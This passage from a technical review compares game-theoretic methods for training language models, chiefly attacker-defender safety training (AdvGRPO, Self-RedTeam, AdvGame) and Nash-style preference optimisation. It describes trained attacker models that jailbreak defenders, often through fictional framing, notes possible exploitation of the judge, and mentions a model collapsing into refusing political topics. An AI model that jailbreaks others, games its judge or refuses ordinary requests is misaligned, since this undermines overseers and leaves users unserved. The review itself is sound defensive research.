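Wen and colleagues present the alternation as an approximate way to solve a sequential game, in which the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt and the attacker chooses prompts with those responses in mind. They prove that if a safe refusal is always available, every response the defender gives at an equilibrium of this game is safe. They don't prove that alternating in phases of 15 steps leads to an equilibrium, and so few steps of GRPO are unlikely to produce anything close to a best response.

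*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which switches between training the attacker and training the defender every 10 steps. Both players are LoRA adapters, so a run of up to 500 steps fits on four A100 GPUs. The defender is Qwen2.5 7B, the attacker has 7 or 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 is the judge. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. When both players start untrained, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

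Training against the smaller attacker reduced the success rate of attacks on the defender from 85.9 to 31.7 per cent, and the defender's compliance from 99.2 to 95.6 per cent. Training against the larger attacker reduced attack success further, to 21.2 per cent, but compliance fell to 88.8 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. However, each figure comes from one training run, and part of the extra robustness may come from the defender refusing more readily.

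Their attackers also lost variety during training and came to put almost every request in the same kind of fictional setting. Rewarding less predictable wording changed how the attacks were phrased but hardly changed their strategy, and another remedy had almost no effect. A defender that meets only one kind of disguise may do poorly against others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their defender's weaker results on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts found online.

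### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam couples the attacker and defender more tightly by using one set of weights for both. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the same model attacker instructions for one turn and defender instructions for the next, then use both turns in a single update. They normalise the rewards separately for each role, which they found important for learning from opposite signals. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a run takes two to four hours on four H200 processors (8 to 16 GPU-hours).

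The ablations compare self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Some runs add supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless requests. The AlpacaEval columns show length-adjusted win rates.

| Training | 7B attack success | 7B AlpacaEval 2 | 14B attack success | 14B AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 33.4 | 74.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 59.4 | 22.9 | 51.4 | 22.5 |
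| Self-play | 31.8 | 20.7 | 27.2 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with supervised training | 56.6 | 35.6 | 50.5 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with supervised training | 48.9 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 38.1 |

In self-play, the attacker adapts as the defender trains. Without supervised training, this lowers attack success by 24 to 28 points more than defender-only training, but both methods ruin the model's general chat performance. Adding supervised training restores chat performance but reduces the advantage of self-play to 8 points at 7 billion parameters and 13 at 14 billion.

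Self-play without supervised training takes 44 to 48 per cent longer than defender-only training because the model must also generate the attacks. Self-play needs no extra GPU memory.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker came to use one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent under self-play. This is good evidence against very long rounds, but weaker evidence against phases of 10 or 15 steps, which give the attacker far less time to settle on one tactic.

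Paulus and colleagues argue against sharing weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. This claim is too strong, since self-play made all five of the tested models much safer. Wen and colleagues make the more plausible argument that opposite rewards pull the same weights in conflicting directions. When they tested the released 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model with their own judge, attacks succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for MAGIC, which uses separate models. But the released Self-RedTeam model had been through the supervised training that lowers Self-RedTeam's safety by 17 points in the table, so shared weights probably explain only part of the gap.

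### AdvGame: two models in one training loop

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, trains two separate models at the same time. In the Qwen experiments, both players start from Qwen2.5 7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the judge. In the Llama experiments, the defender is Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker is a version of it with its refusals removed, and the judge has 70 billion parameters. One step goes like this:

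```
for each seed, harmful or harmless
    averaged attacker writes two prompts
    judge checks that each prompt keeps the seed's meaning
    averaged defender writes two responses to each valid prompt
    judge picks the better response to each prompt
    judge compares the two prompts by their better responses
update the attacker on its winning and losing prompts
update the defender on its winning and losing responses
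move both averaged models towards the new weights
```

Each seed therefore needs up to six generated texts and five judgements. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that keeps it. Comparing the prompts by their better responses trains the attacker against a slightly improved defender, an idea borrowed from the optimistic methods described earlier. This way of comparing prompts slightly improved the final defender.

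The defender is rewarded for *deflecting* on a harmful seed, which means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information without answering the request. On a harmless seed, it is rewarded for complying. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's preferences would be the exact opposite of the defender's, and Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is a bad deflection, so an attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing it, and the defender would learn little about harmful requests.

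AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. The attacker wants compliance on harmful seeds and deflection on harmless ones, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. For a harmful seed, the rankings are:

| Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Harmful answer | Low | High | High |
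| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

The argument is convincing for a judge that scores the quality of a deflection, but it applies less to the zero-sum methods above, whose judges classify responses as harmful or harmless and as refusals or answers. In MAGIC, when the seed is harmful, the attacker earns 1.5 points for a harmful answer and −1.5 for a refusal, not counting a reward for correct formatting. If the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker earns −0.5, so it still has good reason to seek a harmful answer. The AdvGame ablations don't include a zero-sum version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

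In pairwise judging, the judge scores both responses together from 0 to 10, and the higher score wins. Training with the DPO loss uses only which response won, not the scores themselves. When the judge scored each response separately, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent, even though the reward curves during training looked better. The curves aren't comparable because the judging methods differed, but this pattern would be expected if the models had learned to exploit the judge.

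**Generation from averaged models.** Exponential moving averages of the two models' weights generate all the text, and these averaged models are also the final product. With the reported decay of 0.95, an average covers roughly the last 20 updates, and its weights are about 19 updates old on average. (The printed formula, read literally, would give the newest weights 95 per cent of the total. The averaged model would then be almost identical to the current one, which is hard to square with how much the averaging mattered.)

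Averaging introduces staleness deliberately, and whether it helps depends on the loss. With the DPO loss, removing averaging raised attack success from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. In a version trained with GRPO, adding averaging raised attack success from 22.3 to 55.6 per cent. These results fit the earlier evidence that contrastive losses tolerate old data better than policy gradients do.

Training ran on 16 H200 GPUs, eight for generation and eight for updates, for up to 48 hours or 1,000 steps. That is at most 768 GPU-hours, or 48 to 96 times as many as a typical Self-RedTeam run used, so the comparison below doesn't hold compute equal. Higher is better in the last two rows, and lower is better in the others.

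| Measure | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attack success | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| HarmBench attack success | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| DAN attack success | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildJailbreak compliance | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
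| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

The Qwen defender did very well against both ready-made attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and attacks that could adapt to it. PAIR, in which another language model keeps refining its prompt, succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time against it, compared with 45.0 per cent against the original model. The Llama defender did less well. It refuses 30 per cent of the harmless prompts and barely improves on DAN. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write enough convincing prompts that look harmful but aren't.

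The attacker is useful on its own. Given ten tries per request, it succeeded against the original Qwen model 55.6 per cent of the time, and against the AdvGame defender 11.3 per cent.

### What the ablations isolate

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 16.6 | 5.1 | 15.0 |
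| Responses scored separately | 30.8 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| No averaged models | 49.5 | 19.9 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker learned only to use the correct output format, but the defender trained against it still achieved 87 per cent of the full method's improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Training against an adapting attacker roughly halved the remaining WildJailbreak failures. Averaging had a much larger effect than letting the attacker adapt. Joint training without averaging left attack success three times as high as training against a fixed attacker with averaging. Part of that gap may come from the final model, because the run without averaging may also have been tested without averaged weights.

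None of these runs alternates between updating the attacker and updating the defender. Paulus and colleagues say that alternation is inefficient and potentially unstable, but they cite a general textbook on numerical optimisation to support this. Their ablations show that an adapting attacker and smoothing both help. They don't show that updating both models together is better than updating them in turn. Testing that would require an alternating run with the same losses, averaging, judge and compute.

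MAGIC's ablations give mixed support for letting the attacker adapt. Freezing the attacker lowered attack success from 19.8 to 12.7 per cent, but it also lowered compliance from 96.8 to 91.6 per cent and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.2 to 23.5. In MAGIC, the adapting attacker mainly helped the defender learn when not to refuse. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned 20 rewriting styles, whereas AdvGame's had learned almost nothing about attacking. A frozen attacker may be adequate for lowering attack success if it is strong enough to begin with.

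Bullwinkel and colleagues came closest to testing the schedule itself when they varied the length of each phase in AdvGRPO. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of attack success over three training runs of 300 steps.

| Phase length | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| 1 step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

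They label the second version "without alternating", but each model still waits while the other takes its step. This is as close to joint training as alternation can get. The averages slightly favour longer phases, but the evidence is weak because the largest difference, 5.3 points on DAN, has a standard error of about 4.8. Starting with an untrained attacker did more harm, raising WildJailbreak attack success to 32.1 per cent, though with a standard deviation of 16.9.

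All these runs were stable, including those with one-step phases. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in joint training, but the one-step runs make it unlikely that alternation explains GRPO's success in AdvGRPO. The reward design, the trained attacker and the use of adapters are all possible explanations.

Comparing the published results for Qwen2.5 7B doesn't settle the question either:

| Method | Schedule | Attack success, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
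|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Switch every 15 steps | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Switch every 10 steps | 85.9 → 31.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Switch every 10 steps | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 |
| Self-RedTeam | Joint, shared weights | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | Joint, separate weights | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100.0 → 94.4 |

The joint methods have both the lowest and the highest final attack success. Scores for the same untrained model range from 69.6 to 86.4, mainly because the groups used different judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGame's published scores with their own, so AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak might be smaller if the same judge scored both.

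### Whether the order of updates should matter

Paulus and colleagues point out that the defender's problem separates by prompt. If the defender could learn each response independently and knew the original seed, its best response to a prompt wouldn't depend on how often the attacker used that prompt. The models then wouldn't cycle through strategies, and one could train the defender on every prompt, then train the attacker, with no further rounds.

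In practice, a defender can train on only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the attacker's main role is to select useful ones. A strong attacker that produces varied prompts therefore matters more than one that is perfectly synchronised with the defender.

Circling could still occur with ambiguous prompts, because the defender doesn't see the seed. Suppose the attacker can use the same wording for a harmful seed and a harmless one. If the defender usually complies, the attacker's best strategy is to use the wording for harmful seeds. The defender then learns to deflect, so the attacker switches to harmless seeds, and the defender learns to comply again.

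In a simplified version, x is how far the attacker favours harmful seeds for this wording and y is how far the defender leans towards deflection, both measured from equilibrium. With step size α, one update for each player is

```
joint:         x_new = x − α·y      y_new = y + α·x
alternating:   x_new = x − α·y      y_new = y + α·x_new
```

Each joint update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the players are about 145 times as far from equilibrium after 1,000 updates as when they started. Alternating updates keep them on a bounded loop. If each player takes N steps before switching, Nα replaces α. The loop stays bounded only while Nα is below 2, so with α = 0.1 a phase can last at most 19 steps. In this example, short phases are more stable than joint updates, and long phases are the least stable. None of these schedules reaches the equilibrium without a KL penalty or some other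 correction.

An averaged opponent lags behind the current one, which makes the outward spiral worse in this example. But AdvGame improved a lot with averaged opponents, so circling probably wasn't its main problem.

### The case for rounds

While the attacker is frozen, the defender faces a fixed distribution of prompts, so its reward is easier to interpret than in joint training. Training the models in turn also takes less memory, by the earlier count.

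Between rounds, developers can also test the defender for excessive refusals, discard a bad round or change the mix of seeds. Such a test would easily catch a defender that answers only 11 per cent of harmless prompts. Joint runs can save checkpoints too, but going back means restoring both players, and training usually continues while the tests run.

Researchers can also test saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Wen and colleagues did this on 320 HarmBench requests. The attackers improved early on, then progressed more slowly as the defender adapted. The same test can also show whether a new defender has lost the ability to resist an old attacker.

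Short phases lose much of this benefit. Nobody is likely to run a full safety evaluation every 10 or 15 steps, and a system that reserves GPUs for each role, as MAGIC does, may not save any hardware.

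## Simpler methods compared with game solvers

Most game solvers exist because plain self-play, in which a model trains only against its current self, can cycle without approaching an equilibrium. They are easier to justify if plain self-play also fails in practice. This is hard to check with language models because estimating exploitability takes so much compute, but exploitability can be computed exactly in some smaller games.

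### Seven thousand training runs on five games

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven deep reinforcement learning methods on five two-player zero-sum games. The games were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn.

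Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can tell apart. Earlier papers mostly measured exploitability exactly in far smaller games, such as Leduc poker, which has 936. Rudolph and colleagues' software finds the exact best response to a policy in under two minutes.

| Method | Based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases, usually worse |
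| PSRO | Double oracle | Poor in most games, occasional success in Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in all five games |
| R-NaD | A reference policy that moves during training | Matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases, usually worse |
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Policy gradients in self-play | Best, and about equal to each other |

Counterfactual regret minimisation runs a separate no-regret algorithm at every information state. It is the standard method for games small enough to store as a table.

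Each method got 50 randomly chosen settings per game, with three runs of 10 million steps for each setting. The five best settings then got ten new runs each, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result. The 7,000 runs took 345,000 CPU-hours, about 49 per run. Head-to-head matches between the trained policies gave much the same ranking as exploitability.

The results fit the earlier argument about how much computation rounds require. PSRO has to divide its 10 million steps among many best responses, while PPO uses all of them to train one policy. Exact best responses wouldn't solve the problem for fictitious play. Rudolph and colleagues ran it with exact best responses for 512 rounds, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and its exploitability was still 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.29 in the abrupt version. The best versions of counterfactual regret minimisation reduced exploitability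 to below 0.001 in both games.

PSRO sometimes succeeds in Dark Hex, probably because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single best response can be an equilibrium strategy. In the other three board games, the equilibrium requires randomising. Like Dark Hex, a preference game in which one response beats all others would have an equilibrium that doesn't require randomising.

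The comparison has limits, most of which Rudolph and colleagues point out. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only one version of each solver, although PSRO alone has dozens. In preliminary tests, every method was still improving at 10 million steps, so a longer run could change the ranking. The policy-gradient methods may also have had an advantage because their hyperparameter search began from an entropy setting that had already worked well in such games, while the solvers mostly began from their software's defaults.

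### Why ordinary policy gradients can work

MMD (magnetic mirror descent) looks for the policy that maximises

```
average payoff  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)  −  η · KL(π ‖ π_t)
```

This has the same form as the update in INPO, the mirror descent method for language models. In these games, π_ref gives every move equal probability. PPO has similar parts. Its clipping rule limits each step, and its entropy bonus pulls the policy towards equal probabilities by rewarding unpredictable play.

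The size of the entropy bonus matters a lot. The best average results came with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the PPO defaults in seven common software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO did badly in earlier papers partly because nobody tried values this high. The benefit of a larger bonus agrees with the rock-paper-scissors calculations, in which the policy spiralled outward under a weak KL penalty but settled under a stronger one.

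Language model training already uses a KL penalty and small steps, so self-play with a well-chosen penalty is a serious alternative to the elaborate solvers. If self-play cycles instead of converging, a developer should probably try a stronger penalty or smaller steps before adding a population of opponents.

The numerical results don't transfer, though. The networks were small and trained from scratch, which took little enough compute to try 50 settings per method. A language model starts from a reference policy that is far from uniform, so a strong penalty keeps it close to its old behaviour instead of making it unpredictable. The study also covers only zero-sum games, and many attacker-defender games aren't zero-sum.

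### The StarCraft league and DeepNash

The strongest case for elaborate solvers comes from games much larger than these. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II, where strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In such a game, an agent that trains only against its latest version can lose the ability to beat older strategies.

AlphaStar therefore trained a league of agents. Its main agents played against a growing population of past agents, most often those that were hard to beat. Other agents, called "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, because their purpose was to expose flaws that the main agents could then fix.

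The league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs (Google's AI processors), and saved almost 900 players. That is about 400,000 processor-hours, or roughly four of the 100,000-hour best responses estimated earlier, though the processors differ.

DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 agent for the board game Stratego, trained without a population of agents. It played about 5.5 billion games against itself using the R-NaD algorithm. Like Magnetic Preference Optimization, R-NaD moves its reference policy in stages to stop the policy from circling without settling at a biased equilibrium. DeepNash won 84 per cent of its games against expert human players.

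Stratego is also too large for some solvers. Its game tree has about 10^535 nodes. Liu and colleagues calculate that a common sampling form of counterfactual regret minimisation would visit more than 10^200 information states in every iteration, whereas a single game visits at most about 4,000.

Both agents show that these methods can work at great scale, but they don't show that simpler methods would have failed. R-NaD usually did worse than PPO in the five smaller games, although 10 million steps is very little training compared with billions of games. For alignment, the league's exploiters may be the most useful part because they serve the same purpose as a red team.

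### A follower that sees the leader's response

Some methods for language models avoid game solvers by changing the game. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has the players move in turn. A *leader* writes a response, and a *follower* reads it and tries to write a better one. The leader's reward is the probability that the judge prefers the leader's response to the follower's.

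This removes the moving target. With a KL penalty of strength β, the follower's best policy is

```
follower(y' | x, y)  ∝  reference(y' | x, y) · exp( P(y' ≻ y) / β )
```

The formula depends on the leader's response y but not on how often the leader writes it, so the follower has a fixed problem to solve. Once the follower has solved it, each leader response has a fixed reward, and the leader's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. In principle, one could train the follower once and then train the leader once.

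In practice, Pásztor and colleagues train the leader and follower at the same time in a single model. The follower gets the leader's response and an instruction to improve it, and its loss is weighted five times as heavily as the leader's. The method generates two responses per prompt, about as many as most preference-game methods.

The table compares the method with Nash-MD-PG and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, needs no critic. It shows how often the training judge preferred each model. All three models started from Qwen2.5 0.5B.

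| Model | Against starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The leader does about as well as Nash-MD-PG, and the follower does better. The follower sees a first draft, but a second attempt alone doesn't explain its lead. When Nash-MD-PG got the same instruction to improve its own drafts, the judge preferred the new version only 49 per cent of the time. The comparison with RLOO is less informative, because the RLOO model had collapsed into giving the same refusal to talk about politics.

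At 8 billion parameters, the results were mixed. The follower had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.4 per cent for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. Without the length adjustment, the DPO model won 40.2 per cent of the time and the follower 34.5 per cent. The DPO model also followed checkable instructions more accurately, at 75 per cent compared with 62 per cent for the follower. However, the DPO model was trained on responses written by stronger models, so the two didn't have equal training data.

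The leader-follower game also has a different solution from the preference game. When the circular votes are split evenly, every leader policy is optimal, even "always A", which loses to C two-thirds of the time. The benefit comes from using both players. If a user's favourite is A, two samples from the even mixture include it 56 per cent of the time and three samples 70 per cent. A leader's draft and one revision include it 67 per cent of the time, and a second revision raises this to 100 per cent because the three responses then cover A, B and C.

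### Computing the equilibrium when the model answers

Another approach leaves the model's weights alone. For each prompt, the *Best-of-Nash* algorithm of Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, works as follows:

```
sample N responses from the unchanged model
have the judge compare every pair
compute the equilibrium of the N-by-N game
answer with a response drawn from that equilibrium
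```

The game now has only N options, so a round of game solving is again a few lines of arithmetic. One version finds the equilibrium directly with a linear program. A second uses optimistic mirror descent and averages its policies, which causes no problems here because each policy is just a list of N probabilities.

With 64 responses per prompt, the method raised win rates against reference answers by 11 to 25 points on three datasets. On the summarisation dataset, it matched the same model trained with DPO. In a test with Qwen3 0.6B, Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent for a model fine-tuned with Nash-MD-PG and 34 per cent for the untrained model. However, the fine-tuned model was trained for only one epoch, with a mixture coefficient of 0.5, a value that did poorly in the 2023 sweep.

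This method moves computation from training to use. For every prompt, the system generates 64 responses and makes 2,016 comparisons. After about 5,000 prompts, it has generated as many responses as the three-round DNO run on Llama. This makes sense for a few important questions, or for producing training data, but not for a popular chat service. A small judge reduces the computation, and on summaries, one with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

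Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the duality gap is at most three times the judge's error multiplied by a coverage factor. That factor is at least 1 divided by the probability of the model's least likely response. For a language model with 10^510 possible responses, the factor is at least 10^510, so the bound is useless. But it does reflect a real limit, since the method can't choose a good response that the model never samples.

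### Replacing the opponent with a formula

Safety training is sometimes a constrained optimization problem, such as maximizing average helpfulness while keeping average safety above a threshold b. The usual method gives safety a weight λ, called a *multiplier*, and alternates between training the policy and adjusting λ. This is a two-player game in which one player is the language model and the other is the single number λ.

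*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) removes the alternation by finding the multiplier first. If r is the helpfulness score and g the safety score, the best policy for a given λ is π_ref(y) · exp((r + λg)/β), rescaled. Substituting this formula for the policy leaves a function of λ alone:

```
D(λ)  =  β · log( average over π_ref of exp( (r + λ·g)/β ) )  −  λ·b
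```

D, averaged over prompts, is convex, so it is easy to minimize once there is a set of scored responses from the reference model. The language model then needs only one ordinary training run, with the reward r + λg.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a risky answer (r = 1, g = 0) or a cautious one (r = 0, g = 1), and that β = 0.1. With λ = 0, the trained policy would almost always give the risky answer. For it to give the cautious answer 80 per cent of the time, λ has to be 1 + 0.1 · ln 4, or about 1.14.

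The method estimates λ from the reference model's samples. If the responses that the trained policy will favour appear once in 10,000 samples, a set of 1,000 will probably contain none of them and give the wrong λ. Training also won't reach the exact optimum, so a developer still has to check whether the final model meets the threshold.

A similar substitution can remove an opponent that is itself a language model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, add a KL penalty to the opponent in a preference game. Its best reply then has a formula too, and the policy only has to maximise

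```
−β · log( average over y' from π_ref of exp( −P(π ≻ y') / β ) )
```

This is a softened version of the policy's worst win rate. In the circular votes with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, "always A" scores 0.42 and the even mixture scores 0.50, the highest possible. The algorithm, PROSPER, also lets the judge score each checklist item separately and trains on whichever item is worst for the current policy.

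PROSPER still alternates between generating responses and updating the model. But every update optimizes the same objective, so scores from different rounds are comparable and the model doesn't have to keep adapting to an opponent that is also learning. Its models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, outperformed all the baselines tested on instruction following and general chat. However, its protection is weaker because the KL penalty discourages the opponent from using attacks that the reference model would rarely write.

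### Best responses written as programs

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rounds of PSRO but greatly reduces the computation in each one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes each new policy as a Python program, so no policy has to be trained by reinforcement learning. The prompt contains the game's rules and either the source code or a description of the current opponents. In one version, the model revises a losing program up to ten times, so 20 rounds take at most 220 attempts.

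The tests used 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors and 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. For rock-paper-scissors, the table shows the average margin against 43 existing programs and the largest average loss to any of them.

| Method | Average margin | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs revised from opponents' source code | +160 | 38 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | +165 | 16 |

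The programs did far better than standard PSRO, but a simpler no-regret learner trained by self-play did slightly better than the programs. In poker, the best version of the programs lost an average of 4.4 per match to a near-optimal player, compared with 58.4 for standard PSRO. That version used an evolutionary search to improve its programs, which takes many more calls to the language model.

The programs are also readable, so a person can see why one bluffs. In alignment, the method might work for an attacker, with a program that rewrites prompts. A short program can't replace the defender, because it can't answer arbitrary questions. Gemini was probably also trained on a great deal of writing about both games, which would help less with an unfamiliar game.

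### How often preferences run in circles

The preference game is most useful when preferences are circular. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium without a penalty is to always give that response. Direct evidence of circular preferences in people is limited, partly because many preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, and a circle needs at least three comparisons. Language model judges are easier to test for circular preferences.

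Published rates of circular verdicts vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found circular verdicts in 4.7 per cent of testable sets of three for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Tossing a coin for each verdict would make a quarter of all sets circular. The study's definition of "testable" leaves out some sets that cannot be circular, which raises the rates.

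Many circular preferences may come from the order in which the judge reads the responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped. Among those, at most 1.7 per cent of sets of three were circular, and half of the test conditions had no circles. This probably understates the true rate, because the filter tends to remove close comparisons, where circles are most likely. Some samples were also small, and finding no circles in 117 sets is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 per cent.

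Random error can also produce circular preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent and A to C 69 per cent, as a Bradley–Terry model would predict. If the judge compares each pair once, the results will be circular 22 per cent of the time. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) assumes that most circles are random errors, though it accepts that some are real. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority would remove many of the random circles and leave the real ones.

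Pásztor and colleagues found a much higher figure, with at least one circle among the responses to 57 per cent of prompts. But they compared 20 responses per prompt, which makes 1,140 sets of three. About three-quarters of the prompts had fewer than ten circles of any length, so less than 1 per cent of the sets of three for those prompts were circular. The judge was also unusually likely to produce circles because it took a majority vote among five scores, some favouring short, simple answers and others favouring helpful ones.

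This matches the argument in *Back to Blackwell* that preference cycles often come from combining several criteria into one verdict. In its experiments, judging each criterion separately reduced the cycles but didn't eliminate them.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without being circular. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats C 78 per cent of the time, and every model of its type requires at least 70. A true rate of 65 per cent would break this rule, even though A still beats both rivals. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule beyond sampling noise in every combination of model and dataset it tested. The preferences it tested were the language models' own choices, for example in moral dilemmas, rather than verdicts on responses. Such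 violations are a reason to use a judge that compares pairs directly, but they don't by themselves make it necessary to solve for an equilibrium.

### How much the equilibrium adds

In the most direct test, Hosseini and colleagues used the same 64 responses and the same judge's comparisons, but chose the response with the highest average win rate instead of computing an equilibrium.

| Dataset | Unchanged model | Highest average win rate | Equilibrium |
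|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Choosing by average win rate adds 10 to 24 points, and using the equilibrium adds another 0.9 to 3.1. With 100 prompts per dataset, that extra gain could be due to chance. The two methods perform similarly because in 73.8 per cent of the samples checked, the response with the highest average win rate also beat all 63 others, so the equilibrium consists of that response alone. Circles among weaker responses don't change the equilibrium in these samples, so the overall rate of circles overstates how often the equilibrium matters.

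Hosseini and colleagues argue that this agreement is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant. They are right that the equilibrium could matter more on other data. If the whole difference comes from the remaining 26 per cent of prompts, the equilibrium gains 3 to 12 points on them. Its guarantee also concerns performance against the strongest possible opponent, which a win rate against one reference answer doesn't measure.

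A separate test on HelpSteer2 compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with a pairwise judge trained from the same network and data. Choosing the best of 128 responses by reward gave a win rate of 64 per cent, and the equilibrium under the pairwise judge gave 68 per cent. Most of this four-point gain probably came from comparing responses directly, since the equilibrium added only about one point on the same dataset in the first test.

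Comparisons of training methods are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues report results for Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-5-mini as the final judge. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

| Method | Solves a game | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | No | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SimPO | No | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| SPPO | Yes | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | Yes | 56.1 | 48.0 |
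| MNPO | Yes | 57.3 | 52.3 |

The game-based methods lead DPO by 1.6 to 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, MNPO leads DPO by almost 7 points, but SPPO falls below the starting model. A single reward model supplied the preferences for MNPO's training, so handling circular preferences can't explain its lead. The lead could come from fresh responses in each round, a better loss or more careful tuning.

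A fair test would give DPO the same number of rounds as the game solver, new responses in each round and an equally thorough search for settings. The semi-online experiments showed that new responses alone can make a large difference. The two families are also hard to separate in practice, since the version of DNO run in its original paper is a form of repeated DPO.

A reward model and an equilibrium can favour different answers even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 90 per cent of the time. The equilibrium policy always answers A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60. A policy that always answers B has an exploitability of 10 points, but it does better than the equilibrium policy against a randomly chosen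 rival. The better policy depends on whether the developer cares more about the strongest opponent or the average one.

The attacker's main purpose in attacker-defender training is to find useful prompts, so a low rate of circular preferences is not a reason to drop the attacker.
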